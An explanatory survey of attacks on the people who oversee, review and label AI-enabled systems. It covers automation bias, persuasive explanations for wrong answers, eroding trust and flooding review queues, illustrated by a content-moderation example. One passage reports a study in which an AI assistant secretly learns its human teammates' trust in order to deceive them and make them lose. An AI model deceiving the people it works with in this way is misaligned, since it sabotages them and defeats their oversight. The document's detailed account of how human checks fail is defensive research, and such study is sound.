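# Attacks on the People Who Operate, Review and Label AI-Enabled Systems

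## What people do in an AI-enabled system and why an attacker would target them

An AI-enabled system is a model together with the software, data, procedures and people through which it has effects. A bank's fraud detector, for instance, consists of a model that scores payments, a queue that holds the suspicious ones, and clerks who release or block them. Most security research deals with attacks on the model, such as altering an image so that a classifier misclassifies it or adding bad examples to the training data. But an attacker can target the people instead. A fraudster who gets a clerk to release a flagged payment gains as much as if the model had never flagged it.

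The clerks are usually there to catch the model's mistakes, and sometimes the law requires them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define such oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its outputs or its use create a risk. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because that person lacks real control over the system.

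That warning concerns honest people doing a difficult job. Researchers have paid much less attention to attackers who try to make them fail. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. An automated filter picked the candidates, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

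### Four roles

| Role | Sees | Decides | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The running system: its state, readings and warnings | Whether to let it continue, adjust it or take over | The system, or its current task |
| Approver | One proposed action, such as a payment or an AI agent's next command | Whether the action goes ahead | That action |
| Content reviewer | One post, image or message that a model or a user has flagged | Whether it breaks the rules | The spread of that item |
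| Labeller | One item and a question about it, often with little context | Which answer is correct, or which of two is better | Nothing directly |

Operators, approvers and content reviewers are all overseers: they can correct or stop the system while it runs. Gaube and colleagues point out that these are roles, not job titles. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool is a user of the tool, and becomes an overseer when they notice that its report is wrong and change it. Someone else in the hospital may oversee the tool without seeing any patient's scans, by tracking its error rate over months and asking for retraining.

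Labellers have more influence than the table suggests, but it is delayed. Developers use human judgements to train and test models, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that errors people make under time pressure end up trained into the system. A labeller's mistake, if repeated often enough, changes how the model treats every similar post from then on, whereas a reviewer's mistake affects one post.

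### An example: a moderation service

Suppose a social network uses a classifier to score every new post and flag those that score above a threshold. Users can also report posts. Reviewers work through a queue of flagged and reported posts and remove the ones that break the rules. Labellers judge a separate sample of posts, and engineers retrain the classifier on those judgements. A supervisor sets the threshold, decides how many posts a reviewer should handle in an hour, and watches the statistics.

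The parts affect one another. If the supervisor lowers the threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful posts, but the queue grows and reviewers have less time for each post. If the classifier passes a post and no user reports it, no reviewer sees it.

Real services have combined AI and human work for years, though the balance between them is changing. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes how Meta used AI detection alongside paid reviewers from outside firms and now plans to use fewer of those reviewers. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times, language models have already replaced half of all human review requests. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reports that people keep the hardest decisions, such as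 appeals against disabled accounts. An attacker therefore has fewer people to target, and each of them makes more consequential decisions.

Two kinds of tool can help a defender think about such a service. A threat catalogue is a structured public list of known attack types, which the defender checks one by one against the system. In a hazard analysis, the defender starts with the outcomes to avoid and looks for every way the system could produce them, including ways no one has seen before.

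Here, "hazard" has the narrow meaning given in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to one such method. It is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In the moderation service, "a post inciting violence stays visible" is a hazard, and an injury is the loss. The service controls whether the post stays up but not whether a reader acts on it. The handbook treats "operator is distracted" as a possible cause of a hazard, so a tired reviewer is also a possible cause rather than a hazard. It warns that analysts who start from such causes tend to overlook others.

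### What an attacker gains

Call the classifier's miss rate *m*: the share of rule-breaking posts that it fails to flag. Call *h* the chance that the reviewer also misses a post that the classifier missed, either because the post never reaches the queue or because the reviewer looks at it and lets it stand. The share of harmful posts that get past both is

*combined miss rate = m × h*

If the classifier misses 5% of harmful posts (*m*) and reviewers miss 10% of those (*h*), the combined miss rate is 0.5%. Out of 100,000 harmful posts, the classifier misses 5,000 and reviewers catch all but 500 of them. If an attacker raises *h* to 60%, the combined rate becomes 3%, and 3,000 posts stay up. A test of the classifier alone would not detect the attack, because the classifier has not changed. To get the same result by attacking the classifier, with *h* still at 10%, the attacker would have to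 raise *m* from 5% to 30%.

The formula has two conditions, both of which appear in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003), which models doctors reading breast X-rays with a computer aid. The first condition is that *h* must be measured on the cases the machine missed. A reviewer's error rate on ordinary posts can't be used instead, because posts that are hard for a classifier may well be hard for people too. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard 6% of the time. If the assistant misses every hazard the researcher misses, that rises to 20%, so the assistant adds nothing.

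The other condition is that *m × h* leaves out part of the damage. Reviewers can also clear a harmful post that the classifier flagged correctly. If *g* is the chance of that, the full miss rate is

*m × h + (1 − m) × g*

Even a small *g* matters because it applies to many more posts. A *g* of 2% lets through another 1.9% of all harmful posts, nearly four times the original 0.5%. So *m × h* helps show why an attacker would target reviewers, but it is a poor estimate of everything that gets through. Some attackers also try to get a rival's permitted posts taken down.

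Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that *h* can move that much while the model stays the same, though their study involved no attacker. They collected 35,613 judgements on safety-related questions from 416 paid raters, some with AI assistance and some without. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, the most common answer among three raters was correct 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when the raters saw a list of candidate answers from the model. This means *h* rose from 63.3% to 79.4%. Overall accuracy barely changed, because raters did better on the questions the model got right. The study did not establish that the assistance caused the difference, and its questions were chosen to be hard for models, so the levels should not be applied to moderation. The direction of the change fits an older observation by Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009),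 in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, that operators may fail to react because the computer raised no alarm. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, instead of checking.

### Missing more, or seeing less

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes two ways a reviewer's miss rate can rise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers. A reviewer who removes a harmful post scores a hit, and one who leaves it up scores a miss. Removing a permitted post is a false alarm. The miss rate can rise because the reviewer's sensitivity falls, meaning they become less able to tell harmful posts from permitted ones, or because their response criterion rises,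 meaning they want more evidence before removing anything.

In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence for harmful and permitted posts follows two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between their peaks:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

where *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A reviewer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a *d′* of about 2.6. Now suppose hits fall to 40%. If false alarms stay at 10%, *d′* has dropped to about 1.0: the reviewer can no longer tell the posts apart so well, perhaps for lack of time or information. But if *d′* is still 2.6, false alarms must have fallen to about 0.2%. This reviewer sees as clearly as before and has become very reluctant to remove anything.

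More time and better information help with lost sensitivity, while correcting a shifted criterion starts with examining the instructions, targets and pressure reviewers work under. A shifted criterion is also easy to mistake for an improvement, because fewer users complain about wrongful removals. Shi and colleagues found what looks like such a shift in one task, where raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. With assistance of the kind described above, accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

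### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer must meet four requirements to be effective.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it. Causal power means being able to make a real difference, for example with a stop button, though a broken button only appears to give that power. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A person who fully meets the other three requirements may still lack this one. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

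The four attacks that matter most for overseers and labellers damage different requirements:

| Attack | Requirement damaged | In the moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting automation bias | Epistemic access | A reviewer takes a low classifier score as proof that a reported post is harmless |
| Overloading reviewers | Self-control and epistemic access; in extreme cases causal power | Tired reviewers have seconds for each post, and some posts spread before anyone opens them |
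| Manipulating or corrupting reviewers and labellers | Fitting intentions if by bribery, self-control if by threats, epistemic access if by deception | A reviewer clears posts for money, or a labeller marks them harmless |
| Falsifying what people are shown | Epistemic access | The reviewer judges a version of the post that differs from what users see |

The categories overlap. Sterz and colleagues list automation bias as a threat to self-control and intentions as well as to knowledge, because people who check nothing for months without consequences can grow careless about the duty itself. They based their assignments on argument and earlier psychological research, and did not measure how much each factor contributes. Still, the scheme is useful enough that *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) builds a threat model on it.

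It also helps assign blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, whatever their intentions. A bribed reviewer is therefore still responsible, but a reviewer who approved a harmful post because somebody had falsified what the screen showed is not, and disciplining that reviewer would leave the actual weakness in place.

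### Why a chosen moment is worse than a random one

Tired reviewers make mistakes on whatever posts happen to come in, but an attacker can time posts for when mistakes are most likely. Suppose reviewers overlook 60% of the harmful posts that the classifier missed during one bad hour of the night shift, and about 8% during the other 23 hours. If posts arrive evenly, the supervisor sees a daily average of roughly 10%, which is also the chance that reviewers overlook an ordinary post of this kind. An attacker who knows about the bad hour can post during it and raise that chance to 60%.

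People also relax their checks after a run of correct outputs, and Fan and colleagues simulated how an attacker could exploit this. Their simulated user worked through ten tasks with an AI model, trusting it more after good results and less after bad ones. Damage peaked when the attacker corrupted two of the ten outputs. Corrupting more did not increase the damage, because the user stopped relying on the model. The study had no human participants, the researchers wrote the rule for how trust changes, and the simulated attacker had full knowledge of the system. It therefore shows that the effect is possible but gives little evidence of how large it would be.

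The attacker may also be able to choose the kind of case. Strigini and colleagues worked through an example of X-ray reading with invented but realistic numbers. On easy cases, the computer aid misses 7% of cancers and the reader then misses 18% of those, so together they miss 1.3%. On difficult cases, the figures are 41% and 90%, so together they miss 37%. If nine cases in ten are easy, they miss less than 5% overall. People who write harmful posts can deliberately make them difficult to judge, and can try again when a post fails. The defender of a moderation service therefore needs to know *h* for the worst hour and the hardest posts, which a monthly average hides.

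## Exploiting automation bias

People check a machine least when they expect it to be right, so an attacker can look for cases where that expectation is strongest. Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). For example, a supervisor makes an error of omission by never opening the fastest-spreading posts because the dashboard shows no warning.

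### The founding experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer that watched the instruments for them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students had to track a moving target with a joystick, watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button in response to each of 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

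Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The aided group still did better over the whole session, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, because the aid was right far more often than wrong.

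The aid was therefore worth having for anyone who had to handle events as they came. But an attacker who could choose when the aid stayed silent would care only about the rise from 3% to 41%.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. People can apparently know that a system is fallible and still rely on it instead of checking for themselves.

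### Professionals who receive wrong advice

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using and questioning language models. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

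Graders who did not know the physicians' groups gave the error-free group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average scores appear to cover all six cases. If so, and if both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound suggestions, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it did not test whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

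Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions unaided, then showed them a model's answer with its cited sources and let them revise. The model's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

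When a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so a persuasive wrong answer may have caused both the favourable judgement and the change of mind. Still, the difference is large enough to interest an attacker who can influence what a model cites.

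Other studies give much lower rates. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images and found that wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate 7% of the time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who used an AI tool to review requests for default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond, caught most of the tool's mistakes. But in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot whose participants were mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied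 little on AI.

These percentages vary partly because they come from different tasks and count different things. Rosbach and colleagues counted right answers that people gave up, while the pilot counted every wrong recommendation that people accepted, including any that matched a mistake they would have made anyway. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the rate of automation bias in moderation, or in any other job where nobody has measured it.

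### When people check least

The evidence that workload increases automation bias is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often, though it seemed to make their estimates less accurate when they did. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which also studies pathology, reports the same pattern and notes that the way the experiment simulated time pressure may partly explain it. A timer in a web experiment is a poor approximation of working conditions at the end of a night shift.

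There is clearer evidence that the effort of checking matters. People defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. But people can also defer when checking is easy. Skitka's students could check each instruction by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, and they still followed about two in three wrong instructions. Being busy with the joystick may have kept them from checking.

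People relax after a run of good outputs. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not isolate their effect. The AI was also fictitious, and a real product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would probably soon lose its credibility.

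Those figures suggest that expertise helps, perhaps because experts have more confidence in their own reading. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found the same difference. Incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all readers of X-ray images and by 9.6 points among students. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested decisions about tutoring, professional tutors who saw a wrong AI label ended up with the wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. Expertise reduced the problem in all three studies, but not nearly enough for a defender to rely on it.

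### From bias to hazard

A machine that errs at random will make many of its errors where people would notice them, but an attacker can choose errors that are harder to notice. Suppose the moderation service's classifier scores 10,000 posts a day, and an attacker gets it to give low scores to 20 posts that incite violence. Its measured accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which the supervisor will probably take for ordinary variation. If users report those posts, a reviewer sees each one with a score indicating that it is harmless. If nobody reports them, no reviewer sees them, and the attacker has caused an error of omission without having to persuade anyone.

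The attacker also has reason to keep wrong outputs rare, because people tend to rely less on a machine they often see fail. The danger is greatest when an item is hard to verify, the reviewer has little time, and the system has been right for weeks.

Zhou and colleagues reported in 2021 that altering mammograms made a diagnostic model misclassify 69.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Five breast radiologists trying to spot the altered images found between 29% and 71% of them. Spotting an altered image is a different task from resisting the wrong diagnosis that comes with it. Dratsch and colleagues later tested resistance directly, using real mammograms and invented advice, and Jabbour and colleagues tested it using an AI that gave systematically biased recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises Jabbour's experiment as showing that the biased advice lowered clinicians'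 accuracy and that a visual explanation of the advice did not remove the effect.

### Explanations that keep a wrong answer credible

Explanations are supposed to help people notice errors. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked whether an attacker could use them for the opposite purpose. Their attacker leaves the model, the input and the displayed answer alone and controls only how the explanation presents a wrong answer. (Explanation tools that misreport a model's reasons are a separate problem.)

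The study had 205 participants, recruited at a US university and on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, and every question came with an answer and a short explanation that a language model had written. Ten answers were right and came with a valid explanation. The other 30 were wrong, with an explanation written to make them convincing. The participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for it: the explanation, their own confidence in the answer, their general attitude to AI, or something else.

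The researchers' main measure is the trust miscalibration gap. For a question *q* and a style of explanation *s*, it is

*ΔT(q, s) = mean trust with the adversarial explanation − mean trust with the benign explanation*

If the gap for a wrong answer is near zero, people trusted that answer about as much as they would have trusted a correct one. If the gap is positive, they trusted it more.

| Ratings | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers |
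|---|---|---|
| Trust rested on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Trust rested on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Trust rested on attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| Easy questions, any reason | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions, any reason | 4.73 | 4.53 |

People based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. The mean of these ratings was almost the same for right and wrong answers. People who drew on their own knowledge clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but they gave only about a fifth of the ratings of wrong answers.

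The gap in trust between right and wrong answers varied most with question difficulty. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard ones. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76) and in business, but about a point less in mathematics, law and history. The explanations people trusted most resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and references or statistics. People generally trusted flattering explanations less. The exact ranking of styles deserves little weight because the design allowed up to 126 combinations, and each had only about 45 ratings of wrong answers on average.

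The headline result calls for care because the wrong answers always came with an adversarial explanation and the right ones with a benign one, so correctness and explanation changed together. The study therefore shows how much trust remained, but not how much the attacker gained. Measuring what the framing adds would require showing people the same wrong answer with a plain explanation and with a persuasive one.

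Grouping people by reason is also a problem, because they chose their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a mistake from their own knowledge would tend to tick "prior knowledge" and so drop out of the explanation group, which would make that group look worse at spotting errors than participants as a whole. Across all the study's ratings, the average was roughly 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, so people did notice some difference.

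Trust was also self-reported, and participants never had to accept or reject an answer. The paper's sample question is about how much they trust the explanation, which is not quite the same as their willingness to rely on the answer. In the nurse-dominant pilot, for example, participants reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

The difference between 4.53 and 4.59 is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.253), but that alone does not prove the two are equal. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so a difference much larger than a fifth of a point is unlikely within the explanation group. This is good evidence of near-equality among people who say they rely on the explanation, but weaker evidence about decisions at work, where three-quarters of the answers would rarely be wrong and the people deciding would usually know the subject.

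### Making people distrust a good system

An attacker may prefer that people ignore the AI system. If the reviewers in the moderation service come to think the classifier is useless, they will clear posts that it flagged correctly, and the attacker will no longer have to evade it.

In the 2023 conference paper *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues tested how the choice of cases affects this attack. They had 225 crowdworkers identify birds in 26 photographs with help from a model that was 96% accurate. For each photograph, workers gave an answer, saw the model's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the model got them wrong. They chose these five at random for some workers, and for others they chose photographs that people usually felt sure about. They left the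 last ten photographs unaltered, and the model was right on all of them.

Workers who had seen the model fail on photographs they felt sure about agreed with it less often in those last ten tasks (*p* = 0.031). They also reported less trust in it, but this difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07), and there was no significant difference in how often they switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. The choice of photographs explained about 2% of the variation in reliance. All four groups in the experiment saw attacks, so the comparison shows that conspicuous failures reduced reliance more than random ones did, but not how much the attacks reduced reliance overall.

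The result is still plausible, because people who see the model fail on cases where they know the right answer lose confidence in it on the cases where they need its help. Defenders can look for clusters of blatant errors on easy cases, which may be an attack on reviewers' trust even if reviewers catch every error and no harmful post gets through at the time.

Lu and colleagues later designed an attacker that estimates a person's hidden trust from their behaviour and decides when an attack is worthwhile. *Learning to Lie* applies a similar idea to a group. Three people played a trivia game as a team with an AI assistant that was secretly working to make the team lose. The assistant learned a model of how their trust changed and used it to influence their decisions. Attacks using either of two versions of the model harmed the team. An assistant with such a model can give correct answers when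 it needs to gain trust and wrong ones when people already trust it.

### Remedies and what they cost

The best known remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, because they make people think before the machine's answer can anchor them. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* draws that conclusion from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. The order may matter less when the advice is mostly good. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis, compared with conventional resources, both as a first and as a second opinion.

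People who decide before seeing the model's answer can still be swayed by it. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all committed to an answer before they saw the model's, and they still abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the model was wrong. Deciding first also loses much of the time that the advice would have saved, because the reviewer has to judge every case in full. And it can't help with a post that never reaches the review queue. A moderation service might reasonably hide the classifier's score at first only for the reports where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

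A less demanding variant slows people down only when they seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Giving counter-arguments when trust was high and supporting arguments when it was low reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance. These figures are best cases, and the method needs a good running estimate of each person's trust, which would also be useful to an attacker.

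Little evidence supports showing people the model's uncertainty. Fan and colleagues propose it as a defence against persuasive explanations but do not test it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tests a related practice, sending people only the questions on which the model has low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of 122 such questions. Seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right but gave no significant gain where it was wrong. Participants who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. An uncertainty display also warns people only about errors the model is unsure of, and an attacker will look for errors it makes with high confidence.

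Warnings and training have had mixed results. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that explaining automation bias in advance cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. Telling students that they must verify each instruction made no significant difference. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to the on-screen instruction or giving the pilot a second crew member, which are probably the first measures an organisation would try. More recent experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggest that warnings had some benefit in a fictitious medical task.

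The remaining option is to make the model's answers easy to verify. Earlier research reviewed by Liu and Gao found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than working it out alone. But the check must actually test the answer. In the dermatology study, citations looked like an easy way to verify an answer, yet physicians were far more likely to abandon a right answer when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one. To verify a classifier's score for a reported post, a reviewer would need to see the full post, the surrounding thread and the relevant rule, all from a source that the classifier's output cannot affect. The model's own explanation of its score would not be enough.

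### Whether an AI reviewer escapes the problem

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) found that language models, like people, can defer to a tool, mainly when the tool reports no problem. An organisation that replaces overly deferential human reviewers with a second model may therefore keep the same weakness, even though the model does not get tired and can check every case.

The researchers asked models to judge whether C and C++ functions contained a security flaw. Each function came with notes from an analysis program. The researchers falsified some of these notes, either to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or to report an existing check as missing (a false alarm). Both kinds of false note could be refuted by reading the code, and the researchers compared each with true notes about the same operations. The study covers eleven model configurations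 and 16,572 audits.

One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. The researchers tested seven more models to confirm the pattern, and four of them lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven models. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. In its written answers, this model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

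When Liu and Gao asked the AI auditor to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could therefore have refuted most of the assurances during the audit, but it mostly did not check them. This is close to the human error of commission, in which a person relies on an aid's output instead of making the check that the output was meant to prompt. In a moderation service, a low classifier score is an assurance of this kind.

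Not every model followed this pattern. One disputed assurances at least as often as alarms, and another flagged nearly everything, so neither affected its answers. The size of the effect may well differ for other models and for the errors that real tools make, because all eleven configurations came from Chinese vendors, most ran without extended reasoning, and the researchers wrote the false notes themselves.

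Instructions were an unreliable remedy here too. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only 7 on a fresh set, which was not significant. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes did little against false assurances. A separate call to the model worked better. It checked each note against the code and passed on a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model gained 6 points, which could be chance. The method doubles the number of calls. Withholding the refuted notes helped less than showing the model that they were wrong.

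## Inducing alarm fatigue and overloading reviewers

Automation bias does most harm when a machine fails to flag something, but an attacker can also cause harm by making it flag too much. In the moderation service, a flood of false flags can make the queue longer than reviewers can clear, so they never see some of the harmful posts. It can also cause alarm fatigue, in which reviewers learn that nearly every flag is false and respond more slowly, less carefully or not at all. And it makes harmful posts a smaller share of what reviewers see. People miss rare things more often than common ones even when looking for them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

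A defender needs to know whether reviewers are suffering from alarm fatigue or are overloaded. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't change the mix of true and false flags they see. Training reviewers doesn't help with posts that nobody opens.

### What 800 false flags do

Suppose the service receives 10,000 posts a day, of which 10 are harmful. The classifier flags 90% of the harmful posts and mistakenly flags 2% of the permitted ones. Reviewers therefore get 9 true flags and about 200 false ones. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are true, is

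*PPV = true flags ÷ all flags = 9 ÷ 209 ≈ 4.3%*

The classifier catches most harmful posts and wrongly flags only 2% of permitted ones, yet roughly 22 of every 23 flags are false. Permitted posts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so the wrongly flagged 2% far outnumber the harmful posts it catches. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising this problem for attack detection, where even very accurate detectors raise too many false alarms if real attacks are rare.

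Now suppose an attacker causes 800 more false flags a day. Reviewers can check 300 flags and pick them at random.

| | Ordinary day | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 9 | 9 |
| False flags | 200 | 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Flags checked | 209 | 300 |
| True flags checked | 9 | 2.7 |
| Flags left unread | 0 | 709 |

The classifier still misses 10% of harmful posts, but the chance that a correctly flagged post stays up rises from near zero to about 70%, even before reviewers get tired. Most of the damage in this example comes from the queue. If fatigue and rarity also made reviewers overlook 30% of the harmful posts they open, instead of 10%, the number they remove would fall from 2.4 to 1.9.

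The calculation assumes that flagged posts stay visible until someone reviews them. If the service hides them instead, the harmful posts stay hidden, but so do about 700 permitted posts a day, and the supervisor will come under pressure to release flagged posts without reading them.

The damage also outlasts the attack. After a week, the backlog is nearly 5,000 flags. On an ordinary day the reviewers can review only 91 more flags than arrive, so they would need almost eight weeks to catch up. The supervisor could delete the backlog, but that would discard about 44 true flags.

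### Queues longer than the staff can clear

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, have had this problem for years. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a typical centre at a large company may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. At ten minutes per alert, the centre would need about 50 analysts working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

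In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million alerts that one security operations centre logged between 2018 and 2022. That is more than 60,000 a day, too many for staff to read one by one. They cite a survey of 2,303 security staff in which 51% felt that their team was overwhelmed.

A more accurate detector would remove only some of these alerts. Analysts distinguish false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the detector worked correctly but the organisation tolerates what it found, such as an outdated program on an old machine. Failed attacks also set off alarms, and an attacker can make many failed attempts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules cause significantly more work if they don't limit repeated alerts or don't separate successful attacks from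 failed ones. Rules that match general signs of an attack also add work, though security teams use them because they believe these rules catch more. When one centre applied the paper's design principles, its workload fell without any loss of coverage.

The 2026 survey of alert screening defines the uninvestigated rate, a simple measure of overload, as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. In the worked example, the rate rises from zero to 70%. A moderation service that tracks only its reviewers' accuracy would miss this change, because reviewers can be accurate about every post they open.

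### Alarms that are mostly false

The most detailed counts of false alarms come from hospitals. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units for 31 days, a total of 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day.

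Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth can set off an alarm for a stopped heart. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 alarms that correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

The hospital caused some of the noise itself by making several alarms audible that the manufacturer had set to silent text. One of these was for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can persist for days, and patients with persistent atrial fibrillation were one of the main sources of excess alarms.

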